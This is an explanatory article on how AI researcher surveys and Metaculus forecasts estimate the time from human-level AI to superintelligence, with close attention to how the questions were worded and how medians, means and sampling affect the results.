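# How long from human-level AI to superintelligence? What researcher surveys and Metaculus forecasts say

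## What is being estimated, and in what form?

AI forecasters often treat the arrival of human-level AI, which can do roughly what people can do, as a separate event from the arrival of superintelligence, which is far better than humans at nearly everything. The length of the gap between them matters for planning, because institutions would have time to adapt over twenty years but almost none in six months.

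Nobody can measure the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence yet, so estimates of it are judgments, and most come from two sources. AI Impacts, a research group, has asked AI researchers about the gap in rounds of its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which it ran with collaborators in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts and be scored for accuracy, has had a question about the gap open since the end of 2021. AI Impacts collects answers as percentages, while Metaculus collects them in months, and they measure the gap from different kinds of AI system.

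### Where the clock starts and stops

Both organisations ask how long the gap would be, assuming human-level AI has already arrived. The answers therefore don't indicate when either human-level AI or superintelligence will arrive. A person who expects human-level AI in 2030 and a person who expects it in 2090 can give the same answer if both think superintelligence would follow within a year. The people who write the questions choose which events mark the start and end of the gap.

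AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) takes as its starting point high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents leave out tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and they judge what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. The survey also asks about full automation of labor (FAOL), when someone could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. *Forecasting AI Progress*, another survey of machine learning researchers, also uses the abbreviation HLMI, but for both "high-level" and "human-level" machine intelligence. It defines the human-level version more loosely, as machines that can collectively perform almost all economically relevant tasks.

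Metaculus starts its clock at weak AGI, where AGI is short for artificial general intelligence. This is a much lower bar. In an early version of the defining question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a single software system qualifies if it can do four things:

- pass a Turing test, a conversation in which it must come across as human, at the level of a particular prize;
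- score 90% on a set of sentences that take common sense to interpret;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

The question's author described all of this as easy for a typical college-educated person. The tests don't cover physical work, scientific research or the cost of running the system, so a machine could pass them all and still be unable to work as a plumber or a chemist.

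The sources also differ on the endpoint. AI Impacts sets it at machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions", where a machine can qualify by being vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. Metaculus sets it at an AI that can do any task humans could do in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in each field. That is a demanding standard, but it may be quite close to HLMI. If so, the period Metaculus forecasters are estimating ends near where the AI Impacts period begins, and the two hardly overlap. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses a third threshold, a system more capable than large organisations of humans. It treats machine intelligence as a continuum, on which any endpoint is partly a matter of choice.

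Two Metaculus questions give some idea of how much the choice of endpoint matters. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) asks for the number of months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. In October 2025 its community prediction, Metaculus's published aggregate of users' current forecasts, was 32.6 months. Another question has the same starting point but ends with a "superintelligent oracle", a system that people judge by its answers to questions. Its aggregate was 22.4 months, which is about ten months, or nearly a third, shorter. Some of that difference may come from who answered, since 332 people had forecast on the first question and 240 on the second.

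Changing the starting point can have a larger effect. Another user, Anthony (2020), asked for the date of weak AGI in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, and in October 2025 the aggregate forecast was October 2027. The forecast for a more demanding "general AI system" was June 2033, five years and eight months later. Adding the gap of about 33 months to October 2027 gives the middle of 2030, roughly three years before the general AI system, which makes little sense if superintelligence is harder to build. Adding one median to another is only rough arithmetic, and about 1,800 people had forecast on the general AI question against 332 on the gap. Still, the 33 months is not an estimate of the time from fully human-level AI to superintelligence.

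### Takeoff and the intelligence explosion

Writers on AI call the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff. A takeoff is fast if it lasts months or less and slow if it lasts many years, but usage varies. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days and moderate if it lasts months or years. Two people who both predict a "fast takeoff" may therefore disagree about its length by a factor of a hundred, which is one reason to prefer numerical estimates.

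The main reason for expecting a short gap goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) imagines a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could do the same in turn, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century, a prediction Vernor Vinge later quoted in *Technological Singularity*. That forecast failed, but its failure is little evidence against his reasoning about what happens after the machine exists.

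Good's argument begins with a machine that is already superintelligent, so it covers what comes after the gap. The modern version starts the loop earlier. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. In the paper's account, AI systems that can do AI research enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems that enlarge it again. The first systems need only be good at AI research, which could happen before HLMI. The paper also lists what could slow the loop, including diminishing returns as the easy discoveries run out, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that take months regardless of who manages them. A person's estimate of the gap depends largely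 on how much they expect these frictions to slow the loop, but respondents can give a number without having a theory about it.

### Two ways to answer

A forecaster can state a view about the gap in two forms. An invented example shows the difference.

An interviewer asks Ana how likely it is that superintelligence will exist within two years of human-level AI, and she says 10%. This is the fixed-years framing, in which the questioner picks the time and the respondent supplies the probability. The remaining 90% could fall at three years, at a century, or at never. If the interviewer then asks about thirty years and Ana says 70%, the time at which she would give even odds must lie between two and thirty years, but her two answers don't determine where.

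Ben answers the other kind of question. He spreads his probability over every possible length of the gap, and his distribution has a median of 30 months and quartiles of 8 and 120 months. This means he gives a 25% chance to each of four ranges: under 8 months, 8 to 30 months, 30 to 120 months, and over 120 months.

Converting Ben's forecast to Ana's form is fairly easy. Two years is 24 months, which falls in the second of Ben's four slices, so he puts the chance of superintelligence within two years between 25% and 50%. If he spreads his probability evenly within that slice, the chance is about 43%, compared with Ana's 10%. He puts the chance within thirty years above 75%, compared with her 70%. They disagree sharply about the first two years and perhaps only a little about the first thirty. Converting Ana's forecast to Ben's form is harder, because finding her median requires a guess about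 how she spreads her probability between two and thirty years.

In its 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts asked about the arrival of HLMI in two forms. One version asked for the number of years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and another asked for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. It asked about the gap to superintelligence only in the fixed-years form, at two years and thirty years. Metaculus forecasters draw a whole probability distribution.

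### Medians, means and two kinds of spread

A report can summarize many people's answers with a median or a mean. Suppose five researchers give the chance of superintelligence within two years as 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 80%. The median is the middle answer, 10%. The mean is the sum divided by five, about 23%, and is higher mostly because one researcher said 80%. Both are honest summaries, but the median describes a typical respondent, while the mean gives weight to a confident minority. A report that switches from one to the other between years can therefore show a trend even if the answers haven't changed. The interquartile range, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, covers the middle half of the answers, here 5% to 20%.

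The same terms apply to a single forecast, where the median is the point with half the probability on either side. The mean of a forecast is often useless. In July 2025, the aggregate on Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) had a median of 29.9 months and quartiles of 8.15 and 120 months, much like Ben's, and it put 12.1% of the probability beyond 600 months, or fifty years. That tail adds at least 73 months to the mean, but we can't tell how much more because forecasters didn't have to specify where beyond fifty years the probability lies. This doesn't affect the median, which would be the same whether those gaps were sixty years or six thousand.

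An interquartile range from a survey therefore usually measures how much people disagree with each other, while one from a single forecaster, like Ben's, measures how unsure that forecaster is. Either can be large when the other is zero. If half the people in a group were certain that the gap is six months and the other half were certain that it is twenty years, they would disagree widely although none of them was uncertain. If everyone held Ben's distribution, they would all be very uncertain but would agree completely.

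The range Metaculus publishes comes from one combined forecast, so it doesn't show how much the 320 or so forecasters disagreed. The range around an ESPAI answer shows how much the researchers' percentages differ, while each researcher's own uncertainty about the gap is already included in their percentage. Comparing the two ranges therefore doesn't show which group is more uncertain.

### Surveys, forecasting platforms and markets

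The incentives also differ. A survey such as ESPAI collects each person's view once, so respondents cannot revise their answers later. They do not see a running average of other people's answers, and they gain nothing by being right. In 2022, AI Impacts told respondents that the questionnaire would take about 15 minutes, promised them anonymity and asked for their current best guesses. An advantage of surveys is that the organisers choose the population, such as researchers in the field, and can calculate the response rate.

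Participants on a forecasting platform are self-selected. Metaculus users can change their forecasts until a question closes, and the site bases its community prediction on the median forecast, giving recent forecasts more weight. Once the outcome is known, Metaculus scores each forecaster, and these scores form a track record. This gives forecasters an incentive to be accurate on questions about elections or inflation. The incentive is weaker on a question about superintelligence, because Metaculus can't score forecasts until someone can establish how long the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence was.

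Metaculus is not a prediction market, though people often call it one. In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. Traders buy when they think the price is too low and sell when they think it is too high, so the price serves as the group's probability. Metaculus also turns a crowd's views on a question into a number that changes over time, and it acknowledges the similarities, but it describes itself as "ultimately" not a prediction market. In *Less Noise, More Truth*, Metaculus contrasts itself with the trading sites Kalshi and Polymarket because its forecasters buy no shares and stake no money. They compete for leaderboard places, medals and, in tournaments, cash prizes.

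*predictive performance on metaculus vs manifold markets* found that, on the questions in its sample, Metaculus forecasts tended to update faster than those on Manifold, a market site where users trade in play money. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum attributed this to more people keeping their forecasts current on Metaculus. The commenter also argued that a busy market should move faster than a platform that relies on users to come back and update, because a trader who is first to act on news can profit from it. A market with few traders has few people with a reason to correct the price.

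True markets on the gap do exist, including one on Manifold where users can trade on whether six months or less will separate AGI from superintelligence. Its endpoints come from polls of Manifold users, who vote every month on whether weak AGI exists yet. Traders are therefore betting on how quickly other users will change their minds, which may or may not match how quickly the machines improve.

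## How likely do AI researchers think it is that far better AI follows within two or thirty years?

In three rounds of ESPAI, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that far better machines would exist within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the survey's version of human-level AI. The median chance of this happening within thirty years was 50% in 2016 and 60% in 2022 and 2023. Only a few hundred people responded in each round, and their answers depend a good deal on how they interpreted the question.

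### The wording

AI Impacts used the same wording in 2022 and 2023, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the full text. Respondents had to assume that HLMI "will exist at some point" and estimate how likely it was that there would be "machine intelligence that is vastly better than humans at all professions", which the question explained in brackets as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". They gave one percentage for within two years of HLMI and another for within thirty years. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had asked experts a similar question in 2012 and 2013.

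AI Impacts did not define "vastly". One respondent could reasonably use it for a machine that does a year of a lawyer's work in an hour, and another for a machine that wins twice as many cases as the best lawyer alive. The question also doesn't specify when HLMI arrives. A researcher who expects it in 2030 is imagining the two years after that with roughly today's factories, chips and laws, while one who expects it in 2100 is imagining two years in a world nobody can describe in detail.

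### Who answered

In 2016 and 2022 the organisers recruited researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. About 350 people took part in 2016. For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts started with researchers with papers from 2021, left a random half of them to another team running its own survey, and contacted about 4,271 from the other half. It received 738 responses (17%), and 536 of these people finished the questionnaire. Anyone who had taken the 2016 survey, or the one behind *Forecasting AI Progress*, got the same questions as before so that AI Impacts could also compare the same researchers over time.

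In October 2023 the organisers wrote to authors from six venues instead of two, and they no longer had to share the list. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a preprint on the 2023 round, reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a rate of 15%. In an earlier pilot, the organisers had offered about 1,000 researchers $50 each and another 1,000 nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone.

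The 2023 survey had nearly four times as many respondents as the 2022 survey, but the number who answered the question about vastly better machines (the gap question) fell from 371 to 282. To keep the questionnaire to about 15 minutes, the organisers gave each person a random selection of topics, and only about one in ten respondents got the gap question, compared with about half in 2022. The 2,778 in the preprint's abstract is the size of the whole survey, about ten times the number of people whose answers produced the 10% and 60% figures.

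Adding four venues might also have changed who answered. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (journal version, October 2025), compared respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had published only at the new venues. The dates by which the two groups gave HLMI a 50% chance differed by about three months. The comparison covered dates for HLMI and other milestones, not the gap, so it is indirect evidence that the two groups' answers about the gap would also have been similar.

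AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods lists a fourth round, in 2024. The organisers ran it that December and published the results in September 2026. A Hungarian press account includes figures on timelines and risk but no medians for the gap question. The figures below therefore end with 2023, although the new round may well have repeated the question.

### Ten percent and sixty percent

| Round | People who answered | Median chance within two years | Median chance within thirty years |
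|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 213 | 10% (interquartile range 1–25%) | 50% |
| 2022 | 371 | 10% | 60% |
| 2023 | 281 | 10% | 60% |

The counts are for the two-year part of the question. One more person answered the thirty-year part in both 2016 and 2023. The questionnaire and the preprint's table both give the longer period as thirty years, but one sentence in the preprint mistakenly gives it as 20.

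Researchers' answers varied widely around the median of 10%. In 2016, a quarter of them gave 1% or less, and a quarter gave 25% or more. Someone planning for HLMI would act very differently on a 1% chance than on a 25% chance.

AI Impacts' summaries for 2022 and 2023 give medians for this question but not means or quartiles, though anyone can calculate them from the anonymised answers it has published. The mean two-year chance may be somewhat higher than the 10% median, because a minority of researchers may have given very high numbers. That happened on another question in the 2023 survey, about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, where the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16%. The 2016 answers to this question were also skewed upwards, with the upper quartile 15 points above the median and the lower quartile 9 points below it.

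The two-year median was the same in all three rounds, but that is weaker evidence of steady opinion than it looks, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. If 30% of respondents answer exactly 10%, the median stays at 10% as long as between 20% and 50% of respondents give a lower number, so opinion could shift quite far without moving it. Round answers can also make a median jump. If 51 of 101 people answer 50% or less and the other 50 answer 60% or more, the median is 50%, but it becomes 60% if one person switches from 50% to 60%. The rise in the thirty-year median between 2016 and 2022 may reflect a real change of mind, but it could also come from a fairly small number of answers near the middle.

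Sampling error in the median is small compared with the disagreement among respondents. With 281 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the wider group's median runs from about the 44th to the 56th percentile of the answers received. If the 2023 answers were spread like those of 2016, that range would fall well inside the span from 1% to 25%. This calculation does not account for how people who ignored the invitation might have answered.

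### How much faster would technology advance?

AI Impacts asked respondents two other questions about the period after HLMI. In the speed-up question, as in the gap question, respondents assume that HLMI arrives. They then estimate how likely it is that machine intelligence will make technology worldwide improve dramatically faster, "e.g. by a factor of ten", within two years and within thirty years of that point.

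The median probability of a dramatic speedup in technological progress was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty years in all three rounds, from 225 people in 2016, 339 in 2022 and 298 in 2023. Both are higher than the medians for vastly better machines. The question gave a factor of ten only as an example, so a respondent who expected technology to advance four times faster might reasonably have called that dramatic.

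The two medians add up to exactly 100% in every round. That may well be a coincidence, but Grace and colleagues found that some people answering the questions about dates seemed to think their percentages for different periods had to add up to 100%, and they excluded some of the answers. In 2023 they excluded no answers to the questions about the period after HLMI. However, their rule on adding up applied only to people who had also given probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible for an event that has to happen "by" a given year. It would have missed a respondent who wrote 20% and 80% to reach a total of 100%, meaning a 20% chance in the first two years and an 80% chance in the years after that. Those answers would make the speed-up certain within thirty years. The published answers would show how many pairs add up to 100%. The medians of the gap question add up to 60% or 70%,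 so it doesn't show the same pattern.

### Is the argument for an intelligence explosion correct?

The other companion question, the argument question, presents a short case for an intelligence explosion. The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself. This feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster over a period of less than five years. Respondents then chose one of five bands for how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct".

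| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| People who answered | 232 | 386 | 299 |

The 2016 and 2022 shares come from AI Impacts' page on the 2022 round, and the 2023 shares come from its page on the 2023 round. These pages are a safer source than the chart in the journal version of the paper, because the chart reverses the questionnaire's labels, pairing "quite likely" with 0–20% and "quite unlikely" with 81–100%.

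The median answer was "about even chance" each time, but the responses in the table point to a probability a little below 50% that the argument is right. In 2016, 49% of respondents chose one of the two lowest bands, so the median only just fell into the middle one. The shares were 46% in 2022 and 47% in 2023. If views within the middle band were spread evenly, the median was between 41% and 44% in every round.

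Respondents also didn't cluster in the middle. In 2023 the four lowest bands each drew between 20% and 24% of them, and only the top band drew fewer. About as many people thought the argument was probably wrong as gave it even odds or better, a split that the median doesn't show. Between 2016 and 2022 the share choosing "likely" rose from 17% to 26% and the share choosing "quite likely" fell from 12% to 7%, but by 2023 both had moved part of the way back.

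The paper describes these answers more strongly than the question allows. According to a caption in both versions, a majority of respondents saw at least an even chance that progress would become more than ten times faster "within 5 years of HLMI being achieved". The question does not mention HLMI, and its central claim is that the loop *could* have this effect. Respondents could accept that claim and still doubt that the effect will happen, so their answers are closer to ratings of an argument's quality than to estimates of an event's probability.

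Grace and colleagues conclude from the three questions that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave it substantial credence. This seems right for the two-year answers. It is less obviously right for the thirty-year answers to the speed-up question, where the median was 80%, because most respondents expected machine intelligence to make technology advance dramatically faster within that time.

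### Do the three sets of answers fit together?

In 2023, each person who got this part of the survey saw only one of the three questions, so the gap answers and the speed-up answers come from different people. Because the organisers assigned the questions at random, the groups should be similar on average, and comparing their medians is reasonable. But nobody can tell from the 2023 data whether individual researchers were consistent.

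In the earlier rounds, some people must have answered more than one of these questions. In 2022, 371 people answered the gap question, 339 the speed-up question and 386 the argument question, a total of 1,096 answers from 738 respondents. The 2016 round had 670 answers from about 350 people. So the older data may make it possible to test whether researchers who expected vastly better machines soon also expected a speed-up soon, which the 2023 data don't.

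A machine vastly better than humans at all professions would be vastly better at chemistry, engineering and AI research, so technology should advance much faster if people put it to work. This speed-up should therefore be at least as likely as the machine itself over any given period. The median estimates are consistent with that, at 20% for the speed-up and 10% for the machine within two years, and 80% and 60% within thirty.

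Researchers might think the speed-up is more likely partly because machines may not need to be vastly better than people to cause it. If a million people work on new technology and, once HLMI exists, companies can run the equivalent of another hundred million researchers, each no more talented than the humans, technology might advance much faster. Chan and colleagues describe a similar mechanism, in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, though their account of the feedback loop starts before HLMI.

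Another reason is that the gap question asks about machines that are vastly better than humans at all professions, so a machine that meets this standard in every profession except nursing and plumbing doesn't count. The overall rate of technological progress, by contrast, can rise tenfold while some fields stand still. The definition of HLMI also excludes aspects of a task where being human is itself an advantage, but the gap question doesn't repeat this exclusion. A respondent who believes that patients will always prefer a human nurse might give a low probability for that reason alone.

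The thirty-year answers are harder to reconcile. If technology starts to advance ten times faster five years after HLMI, the remaining 25 years would contain about 250 years of progress at the old pace, some of it presumably in AI. It is a little strange to expect this and still see a large chance that no machine is vastly better than humans at all professions by the end. Both expectations could hold if the speed-up began late, say in year 25, with only 50 years' worth of progress after it, if it happened mainly in fields other than AI, such as medicine or energy, or if there are limits to how much better than a skilled person anything can be at some jobs. A researcher who gave 80% to the speed-up and 60% to the vastly better machines ought to have at least one of these explanations in mind, but the survey results don't show whether respondents did.

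The argument question can also be compared with the speed-up question, because both concern progress that is about ten times faster. The speed-up medians are 20% by year two and 80% by year thirty. Spreading the 60 points in between evenly over the 28 years gives a chance of about 26% by year five. The median rating of the argument, which covers a period of less than five years, is above 40%. The two would match only if more than a third of those 60 points fell in the three years after year two. That is possible, and someone who believes in the feedback loop would expect any speed-up to come early.

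I think the difference in premises explains more of the mismatch, though.

The argument assumes that AI systems already do nearly all research and development. HLMI requires only that machines *can* do every task, because its definition concerns feasibility, not adoption. Companies, universities and regulators might take years to hand research over to machines that could do it. A respondent who expects such a delay can rate the argument highly and still give a low chance of a speed-up within two or even five years of HLMI. The same delay would affect the gap question, which covers the time from when HLMI becomes feasible to when a vastly better machine exists.

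### What "vastly cheaper" does to the numbers

The bracketed wording in the gap question lets a machine qualify by being vastly cheaper than humans, without being any more capable. HLMI is by definition already cheaper than human workers at every task, so on a literal reading it could qualify just by continuing to get cheaper.

Suppose that when HLMI arrives, a machine does a job for $15 an hour that costs $30 an hour with a human worker, and that the cost of running the machine halves every three years. After two years it costs about $9.50 an hour, roughly a third of the human wage, which few people would call vastly cheaper. After thirty years the cost has halved ten times, to about one and a half cents, or a two-thousandth of the wage. Anyone who expects costs to fall like this and reads the bracket literally should give a probability close to 100% for thirty years, even if they think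 machines will never be much smarter than people.

The median was 60%. Most respondents therefore either did not expect prices to fall so far in every profession or were thinking mainly about capability. Both explanations are plausible. The price of computing might keep falling while the price of a robot that can rewire a house does not, because the robot also needs motors, metal and maintenance. The phrase "vastly better than humans" comes first in the question, so a respondent hurrying through a 16-minute survey might barely notice the text in brackets.

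The explanation that sheer numbers of human-level machines would speed up research has a further complication. Companies could afford to run a hundred million artificial researchers only if each one were vastly cheaper than a human researcher. In research, at least, those machines would already meet the gap question's standard. The difference between the 20% and the 10% then has to come from the other professions, where cheap thinking is not enough, or from respondents who ignored the bracket.

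Most writers use "superintelligence" to mean machines that are vastly more *capable* than people. The bracket, if anything, makes the 10% and the 60% too high as estimates of the chance of superintelligence in that sense. Respondents who read the bracket literally gave the chance of "more capable or cheaper", which is at least as high as the chance of "more capable" alone. Respondents who ignored it were answering about capability anyway.

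### Tasks, occupations and professions

The hardest inconsistency to explain is in a different part of the survey. AI Impacts asked some respondents when HLMI would be feasible and others when full automation of labor (FAOL) would be. HLMI concerns tasks and FAOL concerns occupations, but they sound nearly equivalent because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Yet in 2023 the combined forecast gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 and even odds of FAOL only by 2116, 69 years later. In 2022 the difference was 104 years.

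A machine that is vastly more capable than humans at all professions must at least be better than humans at all professions, which is very close to the definition of FAOL. Superintelligence in the survey's sense should therefore come no earlier than FAOL, or not much earlier. Yet the median respondent to the gap question gave a 60% chance that it would come within thirty years of HLMI. Counting from 2047, that means by 2077, almost four decades before the survey's 50% date for FAOL. Adding thirty years to a median date is rough, and different people answered the two questions, but neither is likely to explain so large a difference.

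Respondents might have understood "professions" more narrowly than "occupations", though this wouldn't fully explain their answers, because HLMI already covers every task, including roofing. In everyday English, "professions" suggests work like law and medicine rather than truck driving and roofing. A respondent who had skilled desk work in mind could expect machines to surpass people at all professions within thirty years of HLMI and still expect some manual occupations to be automated much later. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the difference between HLMI and FAOL. One possibility they suggest is that people may picture physical work when they hear "occupations" but not when they hear "tasks".

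If that is right, it affects both the start and the end of the gap that respondents were asked about. Some may have started from a machine that can do all *thinking* tasks, which would come earlier than HLMI as AI Impacts defines it, and then estimated the chance that a machine vastly better at intellectual professions would follow. Their 10% and 60% would describe a gap between two kinds of software. Others may have included robots at the start, at the end or at both. A caption in the paper also describes the endpoint as AI that is vastly better than humans "in all tasks", although the question uses "all professions". The difference matters because replacing tasks with occupations moved a median date by 69 years. AI Impacts could measure the effect by giving half of its next sample the gap question with "tasks" in place of "professions".

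## Do other surveys of experts agree?

Other surveys agree in part. In Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would come within two years of human-level AI, the same as in ESPAI. For thirty years, the median was 75%, while ESPAI's has been 50% or 60%. One enthusiastic group raised the 75% a lot, and the most-cited AI researchers in the same survey gave 50%. Most later polls are about when AGI or superintelligence will arrive, and their results reveal little about the time between the two.

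### Müller and Bostrom's question

Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports the results of a short online questionnaire they sent to four groups between late 2012 and spring 2013. They defined HLMI as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". AI Impacts' later definition is much more demanding. A machine could meet Müller and Bostrom's definition even if it cost more than the people it replaced and failed completely at a large minority of jobs. They later wrote that they might have done better to specify whether "most" meant most professions or the professions most people work in.

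Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and estimate the chance that, within two years and within thirty years after that, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The online form had "any human" instead of "every human", which probably made no difference.

| Group | Responses | Median, two years | Median, thirty years |
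|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Attendees of two 2012 conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

The overall median probability of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI is higher than the median of every group except the AGI attendees, who supplied 42% of the responses. Müller and Bostrom describe these attendees as committed to the view that AI research should return to building general intelligence. The paper's abstract says that experts expect superintelligence less than thirty years after HLMI. That fits the pooled sample, but the median top-cited researcher put the probability at 50%.

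Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, similarly criticised the survey's dates for HLMI. He pointed out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts by citation, and that people who work on AGI might be predisposed to expect it early. The organisers also ran or hosted the conferences where they recruited the first two groups in the table, so those respondents knew who was surveying them.

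Sceptics may also have stayed away. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI and a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied to check for this, and three answered. Two expected HLMI earlier than their group's average, and the third's dates were earlier than the mean but later than the median. Three people are too few to support a conclusion, and the comparison covered only the dates for HLMI, so it doesn't show whether the people who declined would have expected a longer gap between HLMI and superintelligence.

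### Why the means and medians differ

The mean answer was 19% for two years, above the median of 10%, and 62% for thirty years, below the median of 75%.

At two years, a few high answers pull the mean up, as with the five researchers in the earlier example. At thirty years, a few low answers pull it down, because most people gave a high number and percentages stop at 100. For example, if five people answered 10%, 50%, 75%, 85% and 90%, the median would be 75% and the mean 62%, the same as in the survey.

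The standard deviation, a measure of how far answers lie from their mean, was 24 points at two years and 35 points at thirty. Answers spread evenly between 0% and 100% would have a standard deviation of about 29 points, so many of the thirty-year answers must have been near one end or the other. Some people were close to certain that superintelligence would follow within a generation, and others thought it very unlikely. The median of 75% doesn't show this disagreement.

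Müller and Bostrom's median for thirty years is 75%, compared with ESPAI's median of 60% in 2022 and 2023. Müller and Bostrom also report 62%, but that is a mean and shouldn't be compared with ESPAI's 60%.

### Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows

In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, polled Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), researchers honoured for long and significant contributions to the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, he asked only when we would achieve superintelligence, using Bostrom's definition of an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Of the 193 Fellows polled, 80 replied. None chose the next 10 years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years and 20 chose never.

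These answers are compatible with almost any view of the gap. A Fellow would have chosen "more than 25 years" whether they expected human-level AI in 2060 and superintelligence a few months later, or human-level AI in 2025 and superintelligence in 2100.

Combining the poll with Müller and Bostrom's dates doesn't show how long experts expected the step from HLMI to superintelligence to take. Müller and Bostrom's top-cited researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2050, 34 years after Etzioni's poll. Anyone who shared that view would have put superintelligence more than 25 years away even if they expected it the day after HLMI. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, argued on similar grounds that Etzioni's results were consistent with the surveys he meant to challenge. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years". Walsh found the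 two sets of answers similar if Etzioni's question is read as asking for the date by which HLMI is 90% likely, but he thought the question too ambiguous and the options too coarse to support many conclusions.

Of the 80 Fellows polled, 74 did not expect superintelligence by 2041, and a quarter never expected it. Some of that quarter may have thought that machines would never match people, and others that machines would match people but never become much smarter than the best of them. Only the second view is about the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence, and Etzioni's question doesn't separate the two. Müller and Bostrom's question could have done so, because it asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist.

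### Polls in 2025 and 2026

Interest in the subject has grown a great deal since then, but recent surveys have mostly asked for dates.

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on threats such as human extinction, surveyed its attendees and published answers from the 59 who agreed to share them. They asked in what year there would be a 50% chance of AGI, which they defined as an AI system, or a collection of systems, that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. As in ESPAI, the machines had to be better and cheaper than human workers, but they did not have to be in use. The median answer was 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. An optional question about a 25% chance got 48 answers, with a median of 2030.

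The published questions covered existential risk, AGI dates and how to allocate resources, but not the time from AGI to superintelligence. The three years between 2030 and 2033 reflect uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, not how long superintelligence would take to follow. One respondent commented that their dates would be one to three years earlier if the question covered only computer jobs, because they expected robots to be the limiting factor. For that person, the choice of starting point alone could change the gap by up to three years.

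The online publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, all of whom had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning. According to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report by Playtech, the poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. It defined artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system considerably better than the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields.

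In the poll, 22.3% of the researchers thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Only 5.9% thought ASI already existed, while 20.6% expected it in six to ten years and 12.7% thought it could take more than 25. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 69.6% thought ASI would require a technological breakthrough, compared with just over half for AGI.

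Cybernews asked about the dates of AGI and ASI separately, and neither press report mentions a question about the gap between them. About 23 people said AGI exists and about 6 said ASI exists, so at least 16 or 17 must believe that AGI is here and ASI isn't. By these definitions, they think the gap has already begun, but their answers don't show how long they expect it to last.

It is tempting to go further and subtract the typical AGI date from the typical ASI date. Three invented researchers show why this can go badly wrong:

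| | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 2028 | 2030 | 2 years |
| Researcher B | 2035 | 2075 | 40 years |
| Researcher C | 2060 | 2061 | 1 year |
| Median | 2035 | 2061 | 2 years |

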